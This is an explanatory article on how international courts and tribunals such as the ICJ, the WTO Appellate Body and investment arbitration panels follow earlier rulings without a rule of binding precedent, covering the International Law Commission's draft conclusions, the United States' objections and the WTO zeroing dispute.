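# De facto precedent in international courts and tribunals that have no rule of binding precedent

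## What international law says about earlier rulings

De facto precedent is the practice of following earlier rulings when no legal rule requires it. It is common among international courts and tribunals, which decide disputes under treaties between states, or between a state and a private person or company. Most of those treaties make a ruling binding only on the parties to the dispute. Yet lawyers, judges and arbitrators in these cases constantly cite earlier rulings, much as they would in London or New York. Some governments and scholars regard this as simply careful judging, while others think judges are making law to which no state ever agreed.

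The terms come mostly from national law, and two invented cases help to distinguish them. Suppose that a dozen countries sign a trade treaty under which none of them may charge importers more than "the cost of inspecting" their goods. One country charges honey importers a fee that pays for border inspectors and part of a national food laboratory. An exporting country complains, and the tribunal rules that the cost of inspecting means the cost of the inspectors alone, so the importing country must remove the laboratory's share from the fee. Two years later, a different pair of countries goes to a tribunal under the same treaty over a fee on imported cheese that also helps to pay for a laboratory.

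Stare decisis is the common-law rule that a court must follow earlier decisions of higher courts and, usually, its own. If it applied here, and the honey ruling came from a higher court, the cheese judges would have to follow it even if they thought it wrong. Civil-law countries such as France have a looser doctrine, jurisprudence constante, which gives a long line of agreeing decisions more authority than a single decision. The honey ruling alone would then carry little authority, but if the cheese, wine and timber cases had all been decided the same way, a fifth tribunal would need a good explanation for reading the words differently. The cheese judges would be treating the honey ruling as de facto precedent if they followed it without being obliged to, perhaps because they found it convincing or because exporters had come to rely on it.

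Judges who accept an earlier ruling can still distinguish it, which means declining to apply it because the new case differs in a way that matters. For example, an earlier ruling might hold that laboratory work is not part of inspecting honey, which an inspector can check at the border. If soft cheese is not safe to sell until a laboratory has tested a sample for bacteria, judges in a later case could hold that laboratory work is part of inspecting cheese and leave the honey ruling standing.

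Much of the disagreement over precedent comes from failing to separate three effects that the honey ruling might have. It settles the dispute between the parties, so the losing country must cut its fee. It also informs later readings of the treaty, because any customs ministry unsure what "the cost of inspecting" covers can now consult a reasoned answer and accept or reject it. Finally, it may constrain later judges, if the cheese tribunal has to follow it or at least justify a refusal. The disagreement is about this third effect, since hardly anyone disputes that a ruling settles the case or minds if others learn from it.

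### The treaties and the bodies that apply them

The oldest of the governing texts is the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states. Article 38(1)(d) directs the Court to apply judicial decisions, along with the writings of leading scholars, as a "subsidiary means" for determining rules of law. The law comes from treaties, custom and general principles, and earlier decisions help judges find out what it is. Article 38 also makes this use of decisions subject to Article 59, under which a decision of the Court has "no binding force" except between the parties and for the particular case.

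Two World Trade Organization (WTO) provisions bear on whether rulings should guide later cases, and a lawyer can find support in them for either side. Article 3.2 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the WTO's treaty on disputes between its members, describes the system as providing "security and predictability" and clarifying the existing agreements, which seems to favor consistency. But it also provides that rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in those agreements. Article IX:2 of the WTO Agreement gives the Ministerial Conference and the General Council, political bodies in which every member has a seat, "exclusive authority" to adopt interpretations, by a three-quarters majority. The United States reads these provisions to mean that a ruling cannot bind anyone but the parties, whereas the WTO's appeal tribunal told lower panels to follow its interpretations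 unless they had "cogent reasons" to depart from them.

A WTO dispute goes first to a panel, normally of three people, who serve for that dispute only. The panel's ruling can be appealed to the Appellate Body, a permanent tribunal of seven members with four-year terms, renewable once. Three of the seven hear each appeal, and they consider only questions of law. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members until too few remained. A losing country can still file an appeal, which keeps the panel's ruling from taking effect.

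Investment arbitration has no standing court. A foreign investor who believes that a state has broken an investment treaty can claim compensation before a tribunal, often under the ICSID Convention of 1965, which created the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes at the World Bank. The tribunal usually has three arbitrators. Each side picks one, and the two sides try to agree on the president. The tribunal's work ends when it issues its decision, the award. Article 53 of the Convention makes the award binding on the parties and rules out any appeal. The loser can ask a new three-member committee to annul the award on a few narrow grounds, for instance that the tribunal manifestly exceeded its powers or failed to give reasons, but not on the ground that it got the law wrong. If the honey and cheese disputes were investment claims, six different arbitrators might decide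 them under two separate treaties with similar wording, and no higher body could choose between the two tribunals' answers.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has one full-time judge for each state that is party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe elects each judge for a single nine-year term. A Chamber of seven judges decides most cases that raise a new or difficult point. Within three months of a Chamber judgment, either side may ask for a rehearing by the Grand Chamber of seventeen judges, but a screening panel accepts only exceptional cases. A Chamber can also send a case to the Grand Chamber before deciding it if its answer might contradict an earlier judgment, which gives the Court a way to keep its case law consistent. Under Article 46 of the Convention, a state undertakes to abide by a final judgment only in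 cases to which it is a party, and a committee of governments supervises whether it does.

Article 59 of the ICJ Statute, Article 53 of the ICSID Convention and Article 46 of the European Convention on Human Rights make decisions binding on the parties to the case. Article 38(1)(d) of the ICJ Statute also directs judges to use earlier decisions as an aid in determining the law, while Article IX:2 of the WTO Agreement reserves the adoption of official interpretations for the members. None of these provisions requires judges to follow earlier rulings or forbids them from doing so, which has left room for de facto precedent to develop.

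### How the ICJ treats its own case law

The ICJ has long presumed that it should follow earlier decisions, as did its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice. In 1927 the Permanent Court saw "no reason to depart" from an interpretation in its earlier judgments whose reasoning it still thought sound. In 1998 Nigeria objected to the ICJ's jurisdiction over a boundary dispute with Cameroon. The judges agreed that they could not hold Nigeria to decisions in other countries' cases, but said the real question was whether there was "cause not to follow the reasoning and conclusions of earlier cases". *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2024) quotes both passages. It is a draft restatement with commentary by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly to codify and develop international law.

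The International Court of Justice gave the fullest version of the formula in *Croatia v. Serbia* (2008). It said that earlier decisions are "in no way binding on the Court", but that it will not depart from its settled case law unless it finds "very particular reasons" to do so.

The facts of that case suggest how much room the formula leaves. In 2004 the Court had refused to hear Serbia's suits against several NATO states over the 1999 bombing, because Serbia had not been a UN member when it filed them. Croatia had sued Serbia for genocide in 1999, and Serbia argued that the 2004 reasoning disposed of that case too. The Court let Croatia's case proceed because Serbia had joined the UN in 2000 and Croatia could simply have filed the same suit again. Serbia was already a member by the time of the 2004 ruling, but the Court distinguished the earlier cases on the ground that Serbia, as the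 claimant, had shown no intention of filing new suits. The distinction was rather fine, and several judges dissented.

When the Court gave its final judgment in the same case in 2015, it found "no compelling reason" to depart from an approach it had taken before. The Court has worded the test as "cause", "very particular reasons" and "compelling reason" at different times, and it would be a mistake to read a precise threshold into any of these phrases. But under each wording, the earlier reasoning stands until someone shows why it should not, which gives it much more weight than one would expect from Article 59.

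### The International Law Commission's draft conclusion

The Commission took up the subject in 2022 and appointed one of its members, Charles Chernor Jalloh, to prepare the drafts. In 2024 it provisionally adopted draft conclusion 7, "Absence of legally binding precedent in international law". Under it, an international court's decisions "may be followed on points of law" if they deal with "the same or similar issues" as the new case. They are not binding precedent unless a specific instrument or rule of international law makes them so.

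Jalloh had first proposed a more negative wording, that international courts "do not normally follow" earlier decisions as binding precedents. *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee* (Okowa, 2024) explains why the drafters made the wording positive and what they meant by each phrase. "May" leaves the later court free to decide whether to follow an earlier decision. "Points of law" limits what it can borrow to the legal reasoning. For example, the cheese tribunal may adopt the honey tribunal's reading of "the cost of inspecting", but the order to cut the honey fee concerns only the parties to that case.

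For the condition about "the same or similar issues", the drafters considered requiring similar facts as well as similar legal questions. They decided that this would be too narrow, since courts often rely on past reasoning when the facts differ. The commentary of the International Law Commission borrows a test from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which asked whether the new facts raise the same question that the earlier decision answered. The cheese and honey disputes involve different products, but both raise the question of whether a laboratory counts as part of the cost of inspection. The commentary also requires that the earlier reasoning be capable of generalization. If the honey tribunal had relied on some peculiarity of one country's budget, other tribunals would find little to follow in its ruling.

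The draft conclusion does not describe earlier decisions as "persuasive", though some members wanted it to. According to Okowa, others objected that the notion came from the common law and that the ICJ had not used the term, although WTO bodies and international criminal tribunals had. Without it, the draft conclusion has no term for anything between "may follow" and "must follow", where most of the practice falls.

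The Commission covers the weight of decisions in a separate draft conclusion. Under it, a reader should consider whether the court had a specific competence over the rule in question, how far the decision belongs to a body of concurring decisions, and whether its reasoning remains relevant after later developments. The second consideration is the idea of jurisprudence constante, and the ICJ itself often refers to its "settled" or "consistent" jurisprudence. But a single ruling can also carry weight. The commentary cites the ICJ's *LaGrand* judgment of 2001, which established on its own that the Court's interim orders are binding. The commentary cites the *Lotus* case of 1927 as an example of reasoning that has lost its relevance. The Permanent Court, split six to six with the president casting the deciding vote, accepted that a state could prosecute a foreign ship's officer over a collision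 on the high seas. States disliked the result and reversed it by treaty.

Some courts have binding precedent because a treaty or statute provides for it. The clearest example is the Caribbean Court of Justice. Article 221 of the treaty behind the Caribbean Community makes the court's judgments "legally binding precedents", and the article's title includes the term stare decisis. In the European Union, when the Court of Justice overturns a decision of the General Court and sends the case back, the General Court must accept the higher court's view of the law. A provision can also give earlier decisions weight without making them binding. Under the statute of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, its appeal judges were to "be guided by" the appeal decisions of the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and the Special Court read this as not requiring "slavish and uncritical emulation".

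Certain courts follow their previous decisions unless they find "convincing" or "compelling" reasons not to. The Commission insists everywhere else that there is no obligation to follow earlier rulings, but its commentary accepts that this practice is, to some extent, "a functional equivalent to a rule of binding precedent". The practice still differs legally from a binding rule, though a country that loses the cheese case because of the honey ruling may not see how. Judges who departed from the honey ruling on weak grounds would invite criticism, but they would break no rule.

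In the May 2025 version of the International Law Commission's *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025), draft conclusion 7 became draft conclusion 6, with its wording unchanged since 2024, and the conclusion on weight moved from 8 to 7. Oyarzábal (2025) explained in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee* that the aim was to group the provisions on courts together. In a more substantial change that year, Jalloh withdrew a proposed conclusion on coherence among the decisions of different courts, after members disagreed about whether it fell within the topic. The draft therefore has no separate conclusion on conflicting earlier rulings, which the drafters left to the commentary.

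The Commission adopted the text on first reading on 27 April 2026 and finished the commentaries on 23 July, according to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026). All thirteen draft conclusions have gone to governments, which have until 1 December 2027 to comment, according to the Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)*. The text remains a draft, and even a final version would not bind any court. Oyarzábal counted the Commission among the expert bodies whose work may serve as a subsidiary means, so its conclusions on precedent have much the same status as the rulings they describe.

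## The view that a ruling binds only the parties to the dispute

The International Law Commission's draft allows judges to follow earlier rulings but does not oblige them to. Some governments and scholars think a later tribunal should give an earlier ruling only as much weight as its reasoning deserves. On this view, the judges in the cheese case should read the honey ruling, and they may adopt its account of "the cost of inspecting" if it convinces them. If it does not, they should decide the case as they think right, and they need no special justification for disagreeing.

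One argument for this view is about consent. A treaty binds states only to what they agreed to, and they did not agree to be bound by rulings in other countries' disputes. The other is about accuracy, since judges who defer to earlier rulings will repeat mistakes they would otherwise have corrected. The two arguments fail under different conditions. If the dozen countries in the invented trade treaty amended it to make rulings binding, the objection about consent would no longer apply, but the honey ruling might still be wrong. Without that amendment, the other countries could object even to a plainly correct ruling, because they had never agreed to be bound by it.

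### The United States' statement of 2018

The United States has pressed this view at the WTO for years. In December 2018, it raised the issue at the Dispute Settlement Body, the committee of all WTO members that sets up panels and adopts their reports. It objected to the Appellate Body's position that panels should follow earlier Appellate Body interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. *U.S. Statements at the December 18, 2018, DSB Meeting* (2018), from the Office of the US Trade Representative, contains the full argument.

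USTR first pointed to the members' "exclusive authority" to adopt official interpretations of the WTO agreements. Such an interpretation starts with a recommendation from a specialist council, so every member hears of it and can consult at home before the members make the final decision, normally by consensus. A dispute report gets far less scrutiny, because only a handful of members might take part in the case and the Dispute Settlement Body adopts the report by "negative consensus", meaning it passes unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. USTR argued that if such a report controlled later disputes, it would have the force of an official interpretation without the consent that one requires.

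Under the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the aim of the system is "to secure a positive solution to a dispute". A panel helps by making an "objective assessment" of the facts and of what the agreements require, and it must interpret the agreements by the customary rules of treaty interpretation. Under those rules, it looks to the treaty's words, context and purpose. USTR pointed out that the rules give earlier rulings no precedential value, and concluded that a panel that merely applied the Appellate Body's past reasoning would have failed to do its job.

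Under this view, panels can still consider earlier reports. USTR said that it would encourage panels to draw on reasoning they found persuasive, and that it expected the parties to cite past reports for the same purpose. Addressing an earlier report would probably improve a panel's analysis, even if the panel rejected the report. But a panel must adopt earlier reasoning only because it agrees with it.

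USTR also argued that the Appellate Body had contradicted itself. In *Japan – Alcoholic Beverages II*, a 1996 dispute over liquor taxes, the Appellate Body reasoned that because the treaty gave the members exclusive authority to interpret it, no such authority could exist "by implication or inadvertence elsewhere". In 2008, in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over American anti-dumping duties on stainless steel, it said that the treaty's aim of "security and predictability" implied the cogent-reasons rule. As USTR pointed out, the Appellate Body gave no cogent reasons for changing its position. It had also declined to rule on the claim that prompted the discussion, so the passage was obiter dictum, a remark that the decision did not need and that even common-law courts need not follow.

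These are good arguments, but the 1996 report supports the United States' position less than it seems to. In it, the Appellate Body explained why an adopted report is not a definitive interpretation for the whole membership. A presumption that a panel can rebut is weaker than a definitive interpretation, so the Appellate Body could accept the presumption without contradicting its 1996 report. USTR's question about hierarchy is harder to answer. Once the members adopt a panel report, it has the same legal status as an adopted Appellate Body report, yet the Appellate Body had never suggested that it must follow panels. If predictability alone justified the rule, the Appellate Body should have to follow adopted panel reports too.

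Some other members had shared the worry in 2008. Colombia told the Dispute Settlement Body that a ruling bound only the parties. Another delegation, named as Chile in the text of the American document but as Argentina in its footnote, was relieved that the Appellate Body had not declared an "obligation" but feared that its wording might constrain future panels. Even Mexico, which had won, said only that panels must "pay attention" to the Appellate Body's findings.

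The Appellate Body had also defended its rule on practical grounds, saying that governments take its interpretations into account when they write trade laws. USTR replied that it had cited no evidence for this, and that members look first to the treaty. USTR's account of how governments work seems doubtful. A customs lawyer who drafted a new inspection fee without checking how tribunals had read the relevant article would be doing a poor job, and USTR itself thought that past reports might hold "valuable insight". Its better argument was that members may act on the treaty's text rather than on a reading that could be mistaken. If a country had set its laboratory fee by relying on the text before the honey ruling, the ruling would upset its plans.

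### How far the argument from consent reaches

USTR returned to the subject in February 2020, when the Appellate Body could no longer hear appeals. USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) lists treating past rulings as precedent among several ways the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers, along with missing deadlines and giving opinions on issues that a dispute did not raise. The legal argument is broadly the same as in 2018.

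The report puts more weight on democracy. USTR argued that, under the American constitutional system, it is not legitimate to submit to a rule "imposed by three individuals sitting in Geneva" that neither the US government nor Congress has agreed to. Appellate Body members, unlike governments, do not answer to citizens for trade policy. On this account, precedent is worse than an ordinary adverse ruling because it lets unaccountable judges make law for cases not yet brought.

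One reply is that the United States did consent, by signing a treaty that created a standing appeal tribunal and described the dispute system as a source of security and predictability. USTR had already noted in 2018 that the sentence about predictability contains no "shall" or "may" addressed to judges, and merely describes what the members expected from a system that kept to its rules. That seems a sound answer to the claim that those words create a duty to follow precedent, but a weaker one to a panel that chooses to give earlier reports some extra weight for consistency, since the treaty does not clearly forbid that.

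If the cheese judges ignore the honey ruling and interpret "the cost of inspecting" for themselves, the importing country still has not agreed to the interpretation. It has agreed only to let them decide its dispute. Getting rid of precedent therefore moves the power to interpret from one set of judges to the next. The treaty's members gain control over its meaning only if they use their own power to interpret it, which at the WTO normally requires a consensus.

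*The Role of Precedent in ISDS* (Jarrett, Alschner and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that precedent in investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS), the system of investment arbitration, could even increase governments' control. A rule of precedent leaves individual arbitrators less room to innovate. It also lets governments predict how tribunals will read a given phrase, so they can choose different words in their next treaty. But this works only if tribunals respect the new wording, and Jarrett and colleagues warn that some apply interpretations of old treaties to reformed ones.

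They also describe how governments can lose control over the interpretation of their treaties. Once a line of decisions has formed, arbitrators may keep following it even after the governments concerned have said they disagree. The governments can then amend the treaty or issue a joint interpretation, but both steps are slow and politically delicate, and governments seldom take them. Correcting one treaty also leaves the others unchanged, and there are more than 2,500 bilateral investment treaties. The argument from consent is strongest when the parties to a treaty agree on what it means and a tribunal follows earlier tribunals instead. It is much weaker when the parties are silent or divided, because there is then no common intention for the tribunal to respect.

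### The risk of repeating a mistake

USTR's objection concerned accuracy as well as consent. It argued that a rule of precedent makes sense only if the Appellate Body's first answer to a question is the best one available, an assumption it called "contrary to experience and human nature". Under such a rule, panels would have to apply mistaken answers too, later appeals would build on them, and the law would drift further from what the members agreed. Panels would also have less reason to work through the text themselves, so better readings would be less likely to appear.

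The same worry underlies much of the scholarly case against consistency. In *The Costs of Consistency*, Ten Cate (2013) opposed what she saw as an emerging consensus that investment arbitrators should aim for it. She adopts the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's strict test, under which precedent has force only when a court follows a decision it believes to be wrong. If the cheese judges agree with the honey ruling, they would reach the same result without a rule of precedent. If they find two readings equally good, following the earlier one does no more harm than tossing a coin. The rule makes a difference when they think the honey ruling is wrong, and it then requires them to give the parties an answer they do not believe is right.

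Judges who disagree with several careful predecessors might also doubt themselves. Ten Cate examines this point using the Condorcet jury theorem. Under the theorem, if each voter is more likely than not to be right and all vote independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. Suppose that a legal question has two possible answers and that each arbitrator has a 60 percent chance of choosing the right one. The majority of a three-member tribunal will be right about 65 percent of the time. If five such tribunals independently reach the same answer, the chance that it is right is about 95 percent. But if the last four simply followed the first, their agreement adds no evidence and the chance is still about 65 percent.

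When tribunals defer to earlier rulings, their agreement is therefore no longer good evidence that those rulings are right. This is the best argument in the article, though its assumptions fit arbitration imperfectly. The theorem assumes that tribunals decide independently, which is doubtful even without a rule of precedent, because the same people sit on many of them. The arbitrator Brigitte Stern made this point in 2011 in her dissent from an award against Argentina, where she called the apparent agreement among earlier tribunals deceptive. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer. Ten Cate accepts that the law is often indeterminate, and where it is, judges lose no accuracy by following an earlier ruling. She also concludes from the theorem that a tribunal should hesitate to reject a reading that sixty others have accepted, which brings her closer to the defenders of precedent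 than her title suggests.

Her objection to deference is strongest when there is only one earlier ruling. In 2004 the investment tribunal in *SGS v. Philippines* disagreed with an award issued a few months earlier in a case the same company had brought against Pakistan over similar treaty language. The arbitrators did not see why "the first tribunal in time" should settle a question for all later tribunals. Chen (2019), in *Precedent and Dialogue in Investment Treaty Arbitration*, adds that investment law has no high court that could correct the first tribunal's error. Jurisprudence constante, which gives weight only to a line of decisions, may not protect against such an error, because if the second and third tribunals defer to the first, the line may contain only one independent judgment.

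After Argentina's economic crisis of the early 2000s, American investors brought a series of cases over the same emergency measures. Argentina pleaded necessity, a defense that excuses a state from its obligations in an extreme crisis, and tribunals disagreed about whether it applied. Ten Cate argues that if later tribunals had deferred to the first, one close decision could have exposed Argentina to almost unlimited liability in dozens of cases. The prospect of setting such a precedent could also have distorted the first ruling, by making arbitrators hesitate to rule against Argentina.

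The reply from equality is also strongest in these cases. Investors with similar claims about the same measures, under the same treaty, received different answers depending on who sat on the tribunal. To a losing company that looks like luck, and the company cannot appeal an ICSID award on the law. Ten Cate answers that the fault lies in whichever awards were wrong, and quotes Alexander's remark that "neither two nor two million wrongs can make a right". Disagreement may also have helped tribunals correct errors that strict equality would have preserved. A review committee let one early award against Argentina stand but identified several legal errors in it, and a later tribunal took a different approach to the necessity defense, perhaps because of that criticism.

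Even so, she grants that consistency would be critical if a single tribunal heard all the claims against Argentina. Her doubts about equality arise because investment arbitration relies on about three thousand treaties and temporary tribunals. The WTO has one set of agreements for all its members and had a permanent appeal tribunal. A country that loses a WTO case on a reading of the agreements that its neighbor has just avoided has a much stronger complaint, so the United States cannot simply adopt her answer.

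Schultz (2014), in *Against Consistency in Investment Arbitration*, goes further and denies that consistency is good in itself. According to the abstract, which appears in International Law Reporter's *Schultz* (2013), a bad rule may do more harm when arbitrators apply it predictably than when they apply it now and then. If the honey ruling was wrong, it would be better for only some countries to lose their laboratory fees. This is true, but a good rule also does more good when judges apply it every time. Precedent protects mistakes from correction, but it also protects sound rulings from later mistakes. To show that precedent does harm overall, Schultz would need some reason to expect it to protect more mistakes than sound rulings.

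The difficulty of amending treaties is one such reason. Writers on both sides quote Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court, who wrote in 1932 that it is usually more important for a rule to be settled than to be settled right. Brandeis was relying on legislatures to correct wrong rules, and he made an exception for constitutional cases, where they could not easily do so. Treaties are also hard to amend. Governments appear to see the danger. Jarrett and colleagues cite a study by one of their number, Wolfgang Alschner, which found that states worry more about consistently wrong awards than about inconsistent but correct ones. The case for precedent should therefore be weaker where amendment is harder, unless tribunals are willing to overrule themselves.

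### Saying one thing and thinking another

Deference can also make judges less honest about their reasons. Ten Cate imagines that five tribunals have rejected Argentina's necessity defense and that a sixth thinks them all wrong. The sixth could repeat their reasoning as if it agreed. It could admit that it was following them only for consistency, but that would spoil the appearance of agreement it wanted to preserve. Or it could decide the case on some minor difference in the investor's contract, in which case lawyers reading the award would learn little about what the arbitrators thought of the necessity defense.

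This objection hardly applies to formal stare decisis, since a judge who must follow a higher court can say so, and can even say that the higher court is wrong. De facto precedent invites pretense because arbitrators who deny any duty to follow earlier awards need some other explanation for having followed them. An openly stated presumption, such as the ICJ's rule that it needs "very particular reasons" to depart from settled case law, would remove much of the problem.

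### Parties who had no say in the earlier case

A later party can fairly complain that it never had a chance to argue the earlier case. The cheese-importing country did not choose the honey tribunal, and the honey-importing country's lawyers may have missed its best argument. The complaint is partly about consent. As Ten Cate notes, parties to an arbitration spend heavily on choosing their arbitrators, and presumably want a decision from them rather than from arbitrators whom other parties appointed. The complaint is also about accuracy, since an argument that nobody made in the first case might have changed the result. Argentina, for example, probably improved its defense from one case to the next.

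How serious this is depends on how much the later tribunal defers to the earlier ruling. Chen describes the degrees of deference by citing the "sliding scale" in Zachary Douglas's 2010 article on whether a doctrine of precedent could be justified in investment arbitration. At one end, the earlier ruling binds and the new argument is useless. Further along, the tribunal will depart from the ruling for compelling reasons, or will use it only to break a tie. At the other end, the ruling counts only as far as it persuades. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Should Investment Treaty Tribunals Fly in Flocks* (2013) defends a duty to give cogent and detailed reasons for departing from a consistent line of cases, but not a duty to reach the same result. Under that rule, the cheese importer could still win with an argument that the honey tribunal never heard. Ten Cate would resist even a mild presumption,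 because arbitrators already feel a pull toward earlier awards and she wants them to learn to distrust it.

Her position is harder to defend against the argument that people have planned around earlier rulings. She calls this argument "formidable" and accepts that investment treaties exist largely to give investors a stable climate, but replies that nobody can rely much on past awards when treaties differ and their terms are vague. She also cites the legal theorist Neil Duxbury, who argues that people rely on precedent only because courts already follow it, so their reliance cannot justify the practice. That is a fair objection to starting a system of precedent, but a weaker one to keeping a system people already depend on. She also suggests that parties can reduce uncertainty by choosing their arbitrators, but they choose them after a dispute has begun, which is too late for a ministry drafting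 a regulation or a company deciding whether to build a factory.

Chen wants arbitrators to treat past decisions skeptically but accepts that predictability may outweigh accuracy once a genuine consensus has formed. Some scholars whom Jarrett and colleagues cite think consistency is more important for "rules of the game", such as who may sue and when, than for broad standards of conduct. The award from which Stern dissented depended on such a rule. The treaty between Argentina and Italy required investors to spend eighteen months in the Argentine courts before going to arbitration, but another clause arguably let them skip that step. A company with a claim needs to know in advance which reading the tribunal will accept. If it guesses wrong, it may waste eighteen months in court or lose its case for having gone to arbitration too soon.

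## The view that settled rulings must be followed unless there is good reason to depart: the World Trade Organization

In 1996 the WTO's Appellate Body asked panels to take earlier reports into account. By 2008 it was telling them to follow its interpretations unless they had cogent reasons not to. Under the later rule, a panel hearing the cheese case could still reject the honey ruling, but not merely because it preferred another reading. The rule grew out of a long disagreement over how to calculate anti-dumping duties, in which several panels refused to accept the Appellate Body's decisions.

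### How the expectation grew

The Appellate Body first considered the status of earlier panel reports in the 1996 dispute over Japanese liquor taxes. Those reports came from panels that had decided trade disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) before the WTO existed, when there was no right of appeal. The Appellate Body held that adopted reports "create legitimate expectations among WTO Members" and that later panels should consider them where relevant, but that they bound only the parties to the dispute. On this approach, a government could expect a panel to discuss a relevant earlier report, but could hardly complain if the panel then disagreed with it.

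Bacchus and Lester (2020), in *The Rule of Precedent and the Role of the Appellate Body*, trace how the Appellate Body's language on earlier rulings became firmer. In 2001 Malaysia complained that a panel had relied too much on the Appellate Body's reasoning from an earlier stage of the same dispute, which concerned an American ban on shrimp imports. The Appellate Body replied that it would have expected the panel to rely on that reasoning, and extended its 1996 statement to its own reports. In 2004, in a dispute over American duties on Argentine pipe for oil wells, it said that following its conclusions was "what would be expected from panels, especially where the issues are the same". The 1996 statement had concerned the expectations of governments, which might hope to see a relevant report discussed, but by 2004 the Appellate Body itself expected panels to agree with it.

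### What zeroing does

Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than its normal value, which is usually its price in the exporter's home market. If dumping injures domestic producers, the importing country may charge an extra duty up to the gap between the two prices, called the margin of dumping. Governments disagreed about how to measure that gap when an exporter sells at many different prices.

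Suppose the normal value is 100 and an exporter makes two sales, at 80 and 120. The average export price is 100, so the margin is zero. An investigator who uses zeroing compares each sale with the normal value separately. The first sale is 20 below it. The second is 20 above it, but the investigator records that result as zero instead of minus 20, so it does not offset the first. The dumped amount is therefore 20, and dividing it by the total value of the sales, 200, gives a margin of 10 percent.

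The dispute was about what can have a margin of dumping. The Appellate Body held that only an exporter's product as a whole can have one, because dumping describes how an exporter prices its goods. If the normal value is 100 and an exporter sells one unit at 80 and another at 120, it has no margin, and because the Anti-Dumping Agreement caps duties at the margin, it allows no duty. The United States argued that a single sale could have a margin. The importer who bought at 80 would then owe 20, the importer who bought at 120 would owe nothing, and the government would not have to reduce the first importer's duty because the second paid more than the normal value.

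The agreement does not mention zeroing, and its negotiating history is disputed. USTR's *Appellee Submission of the United States of America* (2008) says that Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore and others proposed language against the practice during the negotiations, and that the United States, Canada and the European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, rejected it. Japan's lawyers, however, said that the negotiators had left out some of the proposals because they thought the new text already prohibited zeroing.

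### The panels that refused

The European Communities lost the first zeroing appeal in 2001, in a case India had brought over duties on bed linen. The United States lost the next in 2004. Both cases concerned initial investigations, in which authorities usually compare an average normal value with an average of "all comparable export transactions". Panels mostly accepted that those words ruled out zeroing in such comparisons, and the United States stopped zeroing in them in February 2007.

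The United States continued to use zeroing in periodic reviews, in which it sets the final duty on goods already imported. The article on those reviews does not contain the phrase about all comparable transactions. Two panels, hearing complaints from the European Communities and Japan, found zeroing in reviews permissible, and the Appellate Body reversed both. Mexico then challenged the same practice in a case about stainless steel, and in December 2007 the panel sided with the two reversed panels.

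The panel acknowledged that the Appellate Body "de facto expects" panels to follow its reports, but wrote that it had "no option but to respectfully disagree". *Panels versus the Appellate Body*, a post on a trade law blog, quotes the panel's reasons. The panel was "troubled" that the Appellate Body's main argument lacked a solid basis in the text. It also pointed to an unusual rule in the Anti-Dumping Agreement that requires a panel to accept a government's interpretation if it is permissible, even if other interpretations are permissible too. The panel therefore only had to find that the American reading was permissible, even if the Appellate Body's reading was too.

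### The arguments of 2008

Mexico appealed, asking the Appellate Body to reverse the panel on zeroing and to find that the panel had failed in its legal duty under the Dispute Settlement Understanding. *The Arguments Before the Appellate Body on "Precedent"* sets out the positions of Mexico and the other governments. Mexico accepted that earlier reports did not generally bind panels, but it complained that after a whole case it now had to appeal findings that the Appellate Body had already overturned, about the same measures and the same country. Thailand added that if governments could not trust panels to follow the Appellate Body, every dispute would need both a panel and an appeal, and the cost would discourage developing countries from using the system.

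The European Communities went furthest, arguing that panels had a legal obligation to follow the Appellate Body. It complained that this panel had given reversed panel reports the same weight as the Appellate Body's own reports. Lester (2019), in *The Origins of the "Cogent Reasons" Approach*, found that the European Communities also introduced the phrase "cogent reasons" into the case, arguing that a panel could depart from an earlier ruling for such reasons, but that a lower body's disagreement with a higher one was not among them. Chile was more cautious. It agreed that the panel had made the system less predictable, but thought that a panel does not break the law merely by failing to do what is expected of it.

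The United States replied that the panel had considered the earlier rulings carefully and explained why it rejected them. USTR pointed out that even common-law courts overturn precedents in exceptional circumstances, and that the WTO had no rule of stare decisis. It argued that treating rulings as "fully binding and definitive" when experts had "openly and cogently disagreed" would damage the Appellate Body's credibility. The American lawyers had also told the panel that they had given "cogent reasons" for thinking the earlier rulings flawed. Lester wonders what critics of the eventual test would have wanted the Appellate Body to say after hearing these arguments, and the post on the arguments suggests that the Appellate Body could have thought the United States would be content with a test of cogent reasons. That inference is generous, since the Americans were praising their own arguments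 rather than proposing a standard. Still, their use of the phrase suggests that it seemed less provocative in 2008 than it did ten years later.

In April 2008, the WTO Appellate Body reversed the panel in *United States – Final Anti-Dumping Measures on Stainless Steel from Mexico*. It reasoned that "security and predictability" implied that an adjudicator "will resolve the same legal question in the same way" unless it has cogent reasons to do otherwise. It also reasoned that WTO members had shown they valued consistent interpretation by creating a standing tribunal with power to uphold, modify or reverse a panel's legal findings. It added that a panel might apply a provision only to the case before it, but an explanation of what the provision meant was relevant to later cases too.

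This second argument, from structure, helps answer USTR's 2018 question of why the Appellate Body need not follow panels if panels must follow it. The answer is that panels cannot reverse the Appellate Body. But the argument does not explain why the Appellate Body should follow its own earlier reports, so the Appellate Body had to rely on predictability for that.

The Appellate Body declared itself "deeply concerned" by the panel's refusal, but did not find that the panel had breached its duty, saying that it had already corrected the panel's mistake about zeroing. It adopted the European Communities' phrase without imposing the obligation the European Communities had asked for. The Appellate Body also did not say whether a panel's belief that an earlier ruling was wrong could ever be a cogent reason. It did hold that the provisions on zeroing in reviews "do not admit of another interpretation",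 although three panels had interpreted them differently.

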